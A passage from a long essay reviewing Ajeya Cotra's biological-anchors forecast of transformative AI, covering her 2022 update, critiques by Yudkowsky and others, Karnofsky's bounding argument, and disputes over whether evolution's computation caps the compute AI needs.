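Cotra rejected two supposed signs that efficient learning had already arrived. The first was that language models could pick up a pattern, such as translating into French, from a few examples in the prompt. She did not count this as a long learning task, because a bilingual person sees the pattern almost at once. The second was EfficientZero, a game-playing system that needed about two hours of play to learn how each game's world behaves, then searched for good moves using what it had learned. Cotra compared those two hours with the 15 to 60 seconds a person might need to see what is going on. One reader called this unfair, because the person has years of experience with moving objects. Cotra would have been more impressed by a model that trained on several video games and then learned a new one in a few hours.

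Another reader doubted that short-horizon models could advance AI research far enough. The models might test many small changes to architectures and training procedures without finding a much more efficient learning algorithm. If automating science requires such an algorithm, the lower bar only postpones the problem. Cotra's argument is strongest if many modest improvements add up, or if the search for a new algorithm can be split into short, checkable steps.

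### The GPT-N anchor

The old short-horizon hypothesis had a typical horizon of about 32 seconds, but a language model gets feedback after about one second. Cotra therefore split off a new anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. She called it "GPT-N", after OpenAI's numbered models.

Training computation is proportional to the horizon, so this change has a simple effect:

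**10^31 FLOP × (1 second ÷ 32 seconds) ≈ 3 × 10^29 FLOP**

The requirement falls about thirtyfold with no change to the model's size or the number of pieces of feedback. Under Cotra's original trends, including her rate of algorithmic progress for the short horizon, developers could afford the GPT-N median in the early 2030s, about four years before they could afford the old short-horizon median.

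The 2020 model already allowed for a one-second horizon but gave it little probability. It put 20% on the short-horizon hypothesis, and only a third of that, about seven percentage points, was on horizons under ten seconds. In 2022 Cotra put "significant weight" on the GPT-N amount of computation.

Like the other anchors, GPT-N refers to an amount of computation, so developers could do more than train a model to predict text. Cotra thought they would most likely add reinforcement learning, with many orders of magnitude less data than the original training used.

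### Cheaper computation and faster research

In 2022, Cotra thought her estimate that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 should have been nearly ten times higher. She had based the original figure on an ageing chip, on rental prices above what large companies pay, and on developers using about a third of a chip's capacity when they could manage about half. Correcting these raises the figure by factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5, or about 9.4 in total. At her original rates of growth, that brings every hypothesis forward by a little over two years.

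She kept the assumption that computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years. *Trends in GPU price-performance* supports this rate with data on 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. According to a later note, the study measured a type of arithmetic that modern machine learning has largely stopped using. The study left out specialised circuits and lower-precision calculations, which have made newer chips much faster for training.

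Cotra also changed how she projected progress in hardware and algorithms. In 2020 she had extended past rates without asking what caused them. In 2022 she favoured a model in which progress depends on how much people invest in research. Profitable AI products would attract more investment, and AI systems could do some of the research before they were transformative. Either would make the compute requirement fall faster or the affordable amount of compute rise faster, without changing the 2020 requirement, but she gave no new halving times. She credited Carl Shulman with raising the point and Tom Davidson with developing it.

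### Why Chinchilla made the forecast longer

Cotra's training formula had scaled data with the 0.8 power of the parameter count, and Chinchilla replaced this with direct proportion. She kept the model at the size she had taken from the brain, so the same model needed more data and was more expensive to train.

If the two rules agree at Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters, the new exponent alone calls for about five times as much data at Cotra's central size of 3 × 10^14 parameters. Her trends would make up the difference in a little under two years. Adopting Chinchilla's ratio of 20 pieces of text per parameter could raise the requirement much more. A model of that size would need 6,000 trillion pieces, about 270 times the 22 trillion that one commenter gave as the 2020 report's median. Cotra didn't say how much she had raised the requirement, but it is very unlikely that she raised it 270-fold,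 because she considered the reasons for later dates much weaker overall than the reasons for earlier ones.

Several commenters thought she had the direction wrong. One argued that developers could still train models the old way, so learning a way that takes less computation could only bring transformative AI closer. Another replied that the direction depends on whether the forecaster fixes the model's performance or its size. Reaching a given level of performance takes less computation after Chinchilla, because a smaller model with more data can reach it. The required computation rises if the forecaster instead fixes the size and assumes that the brain is trained about as well as its size allows.

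The commenter who had objected accepted the logic but questioned the assumption. An animal could double the data its brain receives only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, limits that AI developers don't face. Brains may therefore have evolved to be larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. In that case, a network much smaller than a brain could match human performance by training on more data, and Chinchilla would be a reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

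In Cotra's favor, one reader argued that a small network trained for longer may match a larger one's current abilities but still learn more slowly from new data. That would be a reason to keep the model as large as a brain if it has to learn on the job to be transformative. Cotra had just become less sure that it does, which weakens the argument.

The objectors have the better argument about the least computation required. A new training recipe can't raise the true minimum, although it can show that an earlier estimate was too low. Cotra's estimate was only as reliable as the rule she used to calculate how much data a brain-sized network needs. Chinchilla undermined that rule but didn't show that the network has to be brain-sized.

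The Chinchilla rule has held up. The original researchers estimated it in three ways, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reworked the third estimate, which now agrees with the other two. But the original experiments used models of up to about 16 billion parameters, and Cotra's central model is almost 20,000 times larger. Neither the old exponent nor the new one has been tested near that size.

### The new dates

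| Transformative AI by | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | Not listed | About 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

Cotra measured the change for 2036 by comparing odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

**(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.05**

She took this to mean that everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. That factor is based on a starting probability of 15%, her rounded personal estimate. Starting from the 2020 model's figure of roughly 17% gives a factor of about 2.6. The same calculation for 2050 gives only 1.5.

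Some of the factor of three may come from the lower bar rather than from evidence about the original event. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Six milestones for AI automation* that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Readers also questioned the shape of the new curve. Cotra had mentioned a 10% chance by 2026, which left only 5% for the four years to 2030, then 20% for the next six. Her figures gave almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040, but 1% a year in the 2040s. She defended the later slowdown by arguing that spending on training couldn't keep growing so quickly once runs cost tens of billions of dollars. She conceded that 2026 seemed a bit early for 10% and was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028.

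### Moving weight or raising the total

Cotra didn't publish a new table of weights. She said she had shifted weight towards short horizons and GPT-N, but didn't say how many percentage points she moved or how many came from each of the other hypotheses, so readers can't reproduce the 2022 dates by entering her new weights in the old spreadsheet.

Cotra separately considered the 80% chance that scaling would work. Deep learning hadn't stalled in the two years after the report, but this raised her confidence only modestly because she had expected scaling to continue. She also didn't think the methods had to be "pure" deep learning. Transformative AI might well search through possible moves, as DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo does, or look up stored text as it works.

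If the chance that the methods work rises and the relative weights stay the same, the probability for every year grows by the same proportion. Raising that chance from 80% to 100% would lift the 2050 figure from 50% to about 62%, close to Cotra's new 60%. But it would lift the 2036 figure only from 15% to about 19%, far short of her new 35%. Most of the change for 2036 must therefore have come from lower requirements, cheaper computation or faster progress.

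Shifting weight between hypotheses can change the forecast for early dates a lot without raising the total probability that 2020 methods are enough. On Cotra's original trends, more than half of the GPT-N distribution would be affordable by 2036, but almost none of the long-horizon distribution would be. Moving ten percentage points from the long horizon to GPT-N would therefore add more than five points to the 2036 forecast and leave the total across all hypotheses at 90%.

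Cotra counted the faster-than-expected benchmark progress as a reason for earlier dates, but was unsure how large the adjustment should be. Her model started from the brain, so it made no clear predictions about what language models would be able to do in 2022. She compared predicting this to guessing how well a mouse would code if people had bred mice for coding.

### Cotra's later views

By 2026 Cotra was working at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and was writing more about measured progress than about biological anchors. In January she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be nearly fully automated by the end of the year. Her test for full automation was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and have its progress slow by less than 25%.

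Cotra soon found her January 2026 forecasts for software too cautious. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. Cotra had guessed that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded half the time at tasks of about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) raised her end-of-year forecast to over 100 hours.

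METR measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, while the effective horizon in the 2020 model concerns feedback during training. A model can learn from short tasks and later complete a long one. Cotra's March post supports this idea by noting that people routinely divide a year-long project into smaller jobs, though they can rarely split an hour of debugging between several workers. If AI agents could do the same, reliable performance on 80-hour tasks might be enough for projects of any size.

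She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project into parts that people can do without understanding the whole might take two months. The argument still strengthens her case from 2020 and 2022 that a model could do long-horizon work without an equally long training horizon.

In November 2026 Cotra discussed a METR investigation of research at Anthropic. She had no part in the investigation. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. It thought automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued, though its public report omits most of the supporting evidence. Cotra estimated that AI might have to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold to sustain a doubling of overall progress, which is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported informally.

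She had added this feedback to her forecast in 2022, although a doubling is still short of the "manyfold" acceleration she had used as her threshold. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

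## Whether biological estimates can bound a forecast

Karnofsky, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors model but kept using it. He thought it could show which dates for transformative AI would be surprisingly late, but explained in 2021 that he didn't read it as a way to find the most likely year. A climate model, as he understood it, combines estimates of every major influence on temperature into a prediction, whereas Cotra's model leaves out influences that were already obvious and would almost certainly matter.

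His argument has four premises:

1. By about 2060, developers will be able to afford enormous training runs, with models ten times the size of a human brain and tasks that take a huge amount of computation to attempt even once.
2. Brute-force trial and error on that scale would probably produce transformative AI.
3. Developers will have decades, and strong incentives, to remove other obstacles such as missing training data.
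4. If someone finds a cheaper method first, transformative AI will arrive sooner.

He concluded he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived by 2060, and significantly surprised if it hadn't arrived by 2100. He also gave the range of probabilities he could sympathise with.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
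| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

On most topics, he would translate mild surprise into a probability of 60% to 65%. He lowered it to 50% here because he thought the claim carried a burden of proof.

He added that by 2100 developers would be able to afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. That is roughly true only if much of the gain comes from better algorithms, because on Cotra's trends the largest affordable run in 2100 is about 10^35 FLOP. Under the evolution hypothesis, the probability by then is a little under one half, even with all the algorithmic progress she allowed.

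Karnofsky conceded that the forecast could be wrong in either direction for reasons outside the model. Transformative AI could take much longer if some crucial task can't be learned by trial and error, or if nobody can build the data and training environments for it. It could come much sooner if a breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, reduces the need for trial and error. Profitable products could also attract investment that speeds up progress on algorithms and hardware. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by brute force, and thought it more likely that narrow systems would gradually take on broader work until some combination of them could automate enough of science to be transformative.

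### From computation to dates

Karnofsky can expect a different method and still use the cost of brute force, because a cheaper method never raises the minimum:

**C_min ≤ C_A, provided that method A works**

C_A is the computation that method A needs, and C_min is the least that any method needs. If method A works, C_min cannot be greater than C_A. Karnofsky called this bound "soft" because nobody had shown that brute force would work.

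A bound on dates needs more than a bound on computation:

**P(transformative AI by year t) ≥ P(method A works and everything it needs is available by year t)**

"Everything" includes affordable hardware, training data, suitable environments, time to finish the run and somebody willing to pay for it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a large enough run is affordable by 2060 and, if it is, an 80% chance that the data and environments are ready. Then the chance of transformative AI by 2060 is at least 48%. It could be 90%, because the inequality doesn't cover cheaper methods.

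The argument therefore supports only the lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges. His upper ends, such as 50% for 2036, need separate reasons. He said that every case he had heard for 2036 required several uncertain things to go right, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm within 15 years. These are judgments about how fast AI research moves, and they can't be derived from biological estimates.

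Estimates of computation are least useful for predicting dates when training data is scarce. greghb, a commenter who had worked on tests of language ability, pointed out that developers were lucky with language models because people had already written an enormous amount of text to train on. Nobody knew what data would teach a model everything a transformative system needs, or how to tell whether existing data contained it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario project, replied that money can usually buy data. A company spending $10 billion on computation could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build training environments.

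Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of the details and called the objection one of the most compelling against the model. He still expected developers to solve the problem within a few decades, since they would focus on data once computation was plentiful. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about research, so the bound on dates is less firm than the bound on computation.

### Yudkowsky's case against the estimates

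Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the general abilities of a human mind. The essay is an imaginary conversation between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters, including a character called OpenPhil, who gives the answers he guesses Open Philanthropy would give.

In his account, available computing power rises over time while the amount needed for AGI falls as researchers learn more, and AGI becomes possible when the two meet. Forecasters can extrapolate available computing power from past data, but they have no graph of the amount needed. Biology provides only one point, and it comes from a very different process. Natural selection made small random changes to genomes and kept what survived, whereas engineers have ideas, test them and abandon whole designs.

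Yudkowsky illustrated this with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. We know enough about how brains and chips use energy to see that this comparison is useless. He thought comparing computation looked better only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AGI uses it.

The essay also gives reasons to think engineers could eventually need less computation than a brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence with less computation. Yudkowsky put the brain's energy use at around half a million times the thermodynamic minimum for its computation. He thought it very unlikely that evolution's much newer software for general intelligence was close to optimal.

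His argument about paradigms bears most directly on Karnofsky's bound. Developers look for the cheapest and soonest method, which may not be the one a forecaster considered, and three decades is long enough for several large changes in an intensively researched field. Even if brute force would work in the 2050s, that may only be when the most wasteful method becomes affordable. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, a method that needs ten orders of magnitude less computation becomes affordable about 24 years earlier, so a correct upper limit could still be decades later than the likely date.

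Yudkowsky doubted that Cotra's allowance for algorithmic progress covered such changes. Applied to the past, her rate implied that 2006 methods could match any 2021 system if given about fifty times as much computation. But in 2006, researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers. The leading entry in the 2007 round of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 models. Its designers had no standard way to get a better answer by putting the same effort into one large model.

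Cotra allowed separately for breakthroughs, in the shrinking residual, but this adds almost nothing to her forecast before 2036. An example from chess shows why one rate can't settle the matter. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have let a team win in 1995 with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But algorithms matter more if the goal is to play at the 2015 standard, because the old ones can't reach it at any practical scale.

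### The record of earlier forecasts

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats the 2020 report as the latest in a series of similar failures. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second and projected that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They matched it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Around 2006, someone on the internet estimated that evolution had used roughly 10^43 operations and concluded that AGI was nowhere near. When Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character claims to have corrected its predecessors' mistakes, Yudkowsky replies that the last forecaster made the same claim.

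However, Moravec may not have made the failed prediction. Commenters on the essay checked his book and found that he expected a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to do so by 2030. He also wrote of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. Yudkowsky had read the 2010 hardware milestone, which was correct, as a date for AI.

The essay also cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts. A simple trend line fitted the data poorly. The fit improved after he removed all forecasts for dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years away. The pattern is a reason to be suspicious of a forecast of about thirty years, but it can't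 identify an error in the calculation.

Karnofsky didn't find the comparison with Moravec embarrassing. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, also from 2021, he wrote that even Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive next to the ordinary view in 1988 that AI was too remote to think about. Karnofsky's own median was around 2060. His generous standard supports using computation to decide whether AI deserves attention this century, but gives much less support to any particular decade.

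### Whether an estimate can be too high without being a bound

Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character asks whether the calculation gives at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that the architecture probably wouldn't work. He suspects that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with existing techniques, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

The character then argues that if something like the 2020 methods would work with roughly the estimated compute, new paradigms can only reduce the compute needed, so the estimate is an upper bound and probably too high. But if those methods might not work, the character says, AI could need more compute than estimated, and Yudkowsky has no grounds for saying that the forecast is predictably too late.

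Yudkowsky granted that "there's some justice to that." He now held that the biological estimate provides very little information about dates and, separately, that Cotra's dates were too late according to his own, independent view of AI. Kokotajlo instead accepted the long-horizon estimate as a soft upper bound, so he thought the 2050 median was too late.

The essay then offers a way to use biology for people who insist on it. The computation required ranges from what evolution used, for someone with no knowledge of minds, down to what running a single brain takes, for someone who knows how to build one directly. Yudkowsky reckoned that gradient descent had already lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude from the evolutionary figure, and he expected further knowledge to lower it more. He called this "nothing but a clever argument" and didn't rely on it himself.

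Astral Codex Ten's review of the exchange points out that a new paradigm won't necessarily need less computation than the last one. Deep learning needs far more than the programs Moravec knew, which is one reason to think early forecasts gave dates that were too soon. But this threatens the bound only if the older method fails, because otherwise developers could keep using it. The dispute therefore again depends on whether something like the methods of 2020 would be enough.

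Karnofsky didn't expect the exact GPT architecture to produce transformative AI, but he thought something "not too far off" from it was a strong contender. He also thought Yudkowsky's "tentative and probably false" should be "tentative and probably true". Neither of them gave much evidence on this point in 2021, though whether there is a bound at all depends on it.

### What Cotra's report says about its own estimate

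Karnofsky replied that Yudkowsky spends most of his essay attacking an assumption that the report doesn't make. He quoted a passage in which Cotra considers whether transformative AI might arrive by a path unrelated to modern machine learning. She wrote that by the time her chosen route is affordable, somebody may well develop transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". Her model estimates the cost of one path among many, so if that path works and her estimate is correct, the resulting probabilities should be too low.

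This bounding argument answers the charge that Cotra ignored new paradigms. But in the same passage she listed other distortions that make the probabilities too high, and decided that the most reasonable reading was "a rough central estimate", neither especially conservative nor especially aggressive. She admitted that she was mentally combining many considerations that a more principled analysis would handle separately. Some of her technical advisors still considered the probabilities low.

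The weights fit the central reading better. The long-horizon hypothesis alone could supply a bound, since Cotra called it the default and gave an 80% chance that it or something requiring less compute would work. Its median requirement falls to 10^34 FLOP after all the algorithmic progress she allowed. On her trends, spending reaches 1% of GDP in the early 2040s, when developers can afford a run of about 10^31 FLOP. After that, cheaper hardware and economic growth raise the compute they can afford by at most about 36% a year, so it doesn't reach 10^34 FLOP before the 2060s.

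Cotra's median is about 2052, earlier than the long-horizon hypothesis alone would give, because 65% of her weight is on hypotheses that need less computation. Those weights are bets that an approach needing less computation will work. They may be good bets, but someone who wants a cautious upper limit can't rely on them.

A reader who moves Cotra's dates earlier to account for unknown methods risks counting some of them twice. For each hypothesis, she assumed a broad range of "unknown unknown" ways to succeed with the hypothesized amount of computation, besides the one she described, so her weights already include some methods that nobody had thought of. The adjustment should cover only the methods her weights leave out, mainly discoveries that come after the few years of design work she allowed and exceed her assumed rate of progress.

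The result is therefore a soft upper bound on dates only in a limited sense. Later discoveries can bring the date forward, and the model makes little allowance for them. But the distribution over the 2020 compute requirement is meant to be centred on the right answer, so it could be too low as easily as too high.

### When biology does give an upper limit

Two commenters on Yudkowsky's essay worked out a condition under which a biological figure would limit the computation needed. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm has a range in which more computation improves it, and that returns shrink quickly beyond this range. In his account, new algorithms mostly extend the range, and researchers tend to find them soon after the computation becomes available. Carl Shulman had made the related point that computation had grown by many orders of magnitude while human effort on AI had grown by only a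 few, so he thought it made sense for forecasters to give computation the most attention.

Vanessa Kosoy argued that if researchers reliably find nearly the best algorithm for the computation they have, the computation biology uses is an upper limit on what AI needs to match it. AI should need about the same amount if biology's algorithm is also nearly optimal, and less if biology's algorithm is worse. Kosoy added that this holds only if evolution has no access to algorithms that researchers could never find.

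The condition doesn't depend on whether brains and computers work alike. Adam Shimi, defending Yudkowsky, argued that evolution and human research take such different paths that nobody can infer how much compute one needs from how much the other needs. Karnofsky answered that a great difference between two processes doesn't refute the guess that the second needs no more compute than the first. He is right about upper limits, which require only that researchers do at least as well as evolution. Shimi's objection is stronger against a median, which also requires some idea of how much better than evolution they do.

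The same test applies to Yudkowsky's example of the brain's power use, 20 watts. That figure isn't an upper limit on the power of the first AGI, because engineers still get much less computation from each watt than the brain does. Karnofsky thought there was more reason to expect researchers to match the brain's use of computation than its use of power. He added that AI performance improves systematically with computation, and that AI had begun to succeed at vision and speech as its computation came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. These points make computation a better measure than power, but they don't show that researchers are close to the best algorithms.

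Kosoy noticed that the condition supports some of Cotra's hypotheses much more than others. It can apply to the evolution hypothesis, which counts the computation biology used. It could apply to the single-lifetime hypothesis only if researchers can also supply whatever evolution built into the brain before birth. It doesn't support the three neural-network hypotheses, which hold 65% of the weight. Those base a model's size on the brain but calculate its training computation from the scaling laws of 2020 networks. The result isn't an amount of computation that any animal used, so the quality of biology's algorithms can't guarantee that it is enough. If 2020 algorithms stop improving before they reach that scale, developers will need different ones, whose computing needs may scale differently.

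### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In a public post in December 2025, Yudkowsky again criticized Cotra's report, using it as his main example in asking whether Open Philanthropy had let forecasts of long timelines control its funding. In the discussion, he summarized his old objection by saying that nobody knew the date, that her premises were clearly false, and that, if people insisted on a direction for the error, her dates were too late. He thought an honest "I don't know" would have been better than a detailed calculation based on bad premises.

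Several replies defended the report by comparing it with other forecasts. In 2020 Cotra projected a $1 billion training run for 2025. Two years later, a panel of superforecasters, people chosen for their record at prediction, expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had made forecasts about timing too. In 2017 he bet at even odds that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and in December 2022 he guessed that AGI would take surprisingly long. The commenter guessed that Cotra's median for an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy alone would have been about 2056, but did not think her forecasts had clearly turned out worse than his.

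Kokotajlo said that he had replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a point against the model. If the same framework could give 2030 or 2050, he suspected that people chose their date first and then looked for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working through the inputs had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe. The episode supports Yudkowsky's view that the framework itself does little to determine the date. It also shows that people using the framework didn't have to settle on a date near 2050, since Kokotajlo used it to argue for much earlier dates.

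Alexander wrote *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* with about four more years of evidence than Yudkowsky had for his essay. He found no paradigm shift of the kind he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. The scaling laws had mostly held, and progress had been smooth enough to measure in the units Cotra chose. That counts against Yudkowsky's suspicion that scaling would soon run out. However, developers have also added new kinds of training, so nobody has tested the exact GPT design at the size of a brain. The evidence is weaker on Yudkowsky's longer-term claim, because he expected a new paradigm at some point before a date like 2050 and allowed that AGI might come first.

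Alexander nevertheless judged the argument for earlier dates "basically on the mark". He read it as a claim that either deep learning would pay off sooner than Cotra expected, or someone would invent a new paradigm while waiting for it. If the two possibilities are independent, they combine as follows:

**P(by year t) = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − n)**

Here d is the chance that deep learning is enough by year t, and n is the chance that a new paradigm is. If d is 50% for 2050 and n is 30%, the total is 65%. Adding a possible new paradigm raises the total, whatever the size of d.

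This quantifies Karnofsky's fourth premise. Yudkowsky's case for earlier dates is strongest when he uses the logic of the bound, treating deep learning as the fallback and new ideas as the reason to expect something sooner. In Alexander's view, deep learning succeeded without a new paradigm, which was the possibility Yudkowsky had doubted more in 2021.

Alexander put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Arrival anywhere in that range would be consistent with Karnofsky's claim that a date after 2060 would be mildly surprising. That loose limit was enough for someone deciding whether transformative AI deserved attention this century, but it was much less useful to a funder choosing between projects that would produce results in five years and projects that would take thirty.

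## Whether evolution's computation is an upper limit

Cotra set her total at 90% because she thought 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough for researchers to repeat what natural selection did. This argument can persuade people who doubt the rest of her model. In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, Sempere (2022) accepts that literally rerunning evolution would have a high chance of producing something as intelligent as a person, but he doubts that 10^41 FLOP would be enough to do that.

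Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics rarely distinguish the computation evolution used from the computation researchers would need to get the same result with an evolution-like method. Only the second amount could be an upper limit on the computation needed for training. In 2023 they collected the objections and estimated the size of each where they could.

| Objection to the estimate | Effect on 10^41 FLOP |
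|---|---|
| It leaves out the cost of simulating a world | Adds 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP |
| It leaves out everything except neurons, down to the molecules | Raises it to 10^60 FLOP |
| It should start from the energy Earth receives | Raises it to 10^45 FLOP |
| Observers exist only where evolution succeeded | Raises it by up to a factor of a million |
| It ignores the choice of which designs to search | Raises it by an unknown amount |
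| Evolutionary algorithms are inefficient | Lowers it by an unknown amount; one critic would cut the hypothesis's weight to 3% |

### The cost of a world

Neurons fire in response to an animal's surroundings, so a simulation of evolution has to model those surroundings as well as the animals. Sempere compares this to a Go program, which has to keep track of the board as well as run its neural network.

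He gives two reference points for the computation required. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that can perform about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for atmospheric prediction performs 6 × 10^16 operations per second, and its predictions leave out everything below the atmosphere.

Ahuja and Schmidt got the range in the first row of the table by imagining Minecraft's hardware, or the hardware of an older atmospheric simulation, running for a billion years. The larger result is four trillionths of 10^41 FLOP. Running Sempere's weather supercomputer for the full 10^16 seconds would add 6 × 10^32 FLOP, less than a hundred-millionth of 10^41 FLOP.

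These additions are tiny because all 10^21 animals share one world. The result can be very different if the cost grows with the number of animals:

**Total = 10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × (10^4 + e) FLOP per second per animal**

Here 10^4 is Cotra's figure for a nematode's nervous system, and e is the computation needed to simulate one animal's surroundings for one second. Misha Yagudin, who discussed the problem with Sempere, suggested how much various errors would matter.

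| Environment cost per animal-second (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Change | Yagudin's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 1.1 × 10^41 | 10% more | Within the model's precision |
| 10^4 | 2 × 10^41 | Doubles | Concerning |
| 10^5 | 1.1 × 10^42 | 11-fold | A mistake |
| 5 × 10^11 (Minecraft hardware for each animal) | 5 × 10^48 | 50-million-fold | Not rated |
| 10^14 | 10^51 | Ten-billion-fold | A disaster |

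Giving every worm a machine that can run Minecraft is hard to justify. More than nine tenths of the machine's computing power is in the graphics card, which draws a picture for a human player, and *C. elegans* has no eyes. Giving a machine to each of only ten billion larger animals would raise the total by 0.05%. Alternatively, researchers could assign about four machines to each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, which would roughly double the total.

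Smaller additions are more plausible. A worm finds its way by touch and nearby chemicals, and simulating a speck of soil with its moisture and bacteria could easily take more than 10^4 operations per second. A tenfold or hundredfold increase seems quite possible, though nobody has measured it.

The usual reply is that training doesn't need a natural world. Supplying text and code takes almost no computation, and Cotra thought that some abstract mathematical environments might also take little computation and still be rich enough. As she understood it, a system that plays video games uses roughly as much computation as the game itself. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) add in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning could well work better than a copy of nature, which also rewards fast reflexes and sharp eyesight.

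That may be right, but evolution is no longer the evidence for it. Natural selection produced intelligence in the real world, and nobody knows whether it would have in a simpler one. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to describe the least detailed world that would be enough, then gave up. They concluded that they would be speculating about how much computation evolution could have taken instead of estimating how much it did take. Language models are a good reason to think that models can learn a great deal from data that is easy to obtain, but they support the neural-network hypotheses more than the claim that evolution's computation is an upper limit.

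### Knowing what to search

Even with enough computation and a suitable world, researchers would have to decide what kinds of brain their simulated animals could have. Jennifer Lin argued in a prize-winning critical review of Cotra's report that nobody knows how to specify a suitable range of designs. Ahuja and Schmidt quote a passage in which she lists ways that brains differ from the networks of 2020. Signals in a brain travel backwards as well as forwards in complicated patterns, the rules that update its activity from moment to moment seem more complex, and its architecture can change during an animal's life.

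A search can therefore fail if researchers define the range of designs so narrowly that it contains no transformative one, or so broadly that good designs are too rare to find with 10^41 FLOP. Lin proposed defining a range that includes the brains evolution explored, then calculating how much computation different search methods would need, with an exhaustive search as the upper limit. Nobody can do this calculation until someone defines the range, and Ahuja and Schmidt didn't try to quantify the objection.

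There is some evidence that evolutionary search can work across a huge range of possibilities. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes a search that began with empty computer programs, changed them at random and repeatedly kept the ones that performed best. Good programs were very rare, but on simple tasks the search rediscovered neural networks trained by gradient descent. However, the researchers chose the mathematical operations that the programs could use, and people already knew that those operations were enough to build a neural network, whereas nobody knows whether a given set of operations would be enough to build a transformative design.

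Cotra raised a similar difficulty with the genome hypothesis. She thought researchers could design a genome-like architecture only if they learned how the human genome directs the growth of a brain or invented something at least as effective. A rerun of evolution that used compact genomes would face the same problem.

Researchers could avoid this problem by simulating the chemistry that turns DNA into a body. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blog post by Meandering Moose, argues that a true upper limit requires something close to this. Evolution changes DNA, and an animal's neurons affect its descendants' DNA only by helping it survive and reproduce, as its heart and gut do.

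The post assumes one operation per second for each atom. It counts 10^28 atoms in a person and 10^10 people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^60 FLOP, although the post gives 10^70. The true figure would probably be higher, because the computation needed to simulate atoms grows faster than the number of atoms. Meandering Moose doesn't expect anyone to need such a simulation.

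The less computation the simulation uses, the more researchers have to understand in advance. At 10^60 FLOP, much of the process by which genes produce brains would follow from the simulated chemistry. Researchers with only 10^41 FLOP would have to write their own rules for how a brain grows and changes, and the computation would be enough only if those rules were good enough.

### What our own existence shows

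Even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, observers on that planet would find that it had succeeded there, as we do on Earth. If success were that unlikely, a single repeat of Earth's computation would almost certainly fail. Shulman and Bostrom examined whether anything we observe can rule out odds that low.

The answer depends partly on how to reason from the fact that one exists, which philosophers haven't settled. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as though they were randomly chosen from all observers of some kind. Every observer who evolved comes from a planet where evolution succeeded, so our planet's success doesn't tell us whether success is common.

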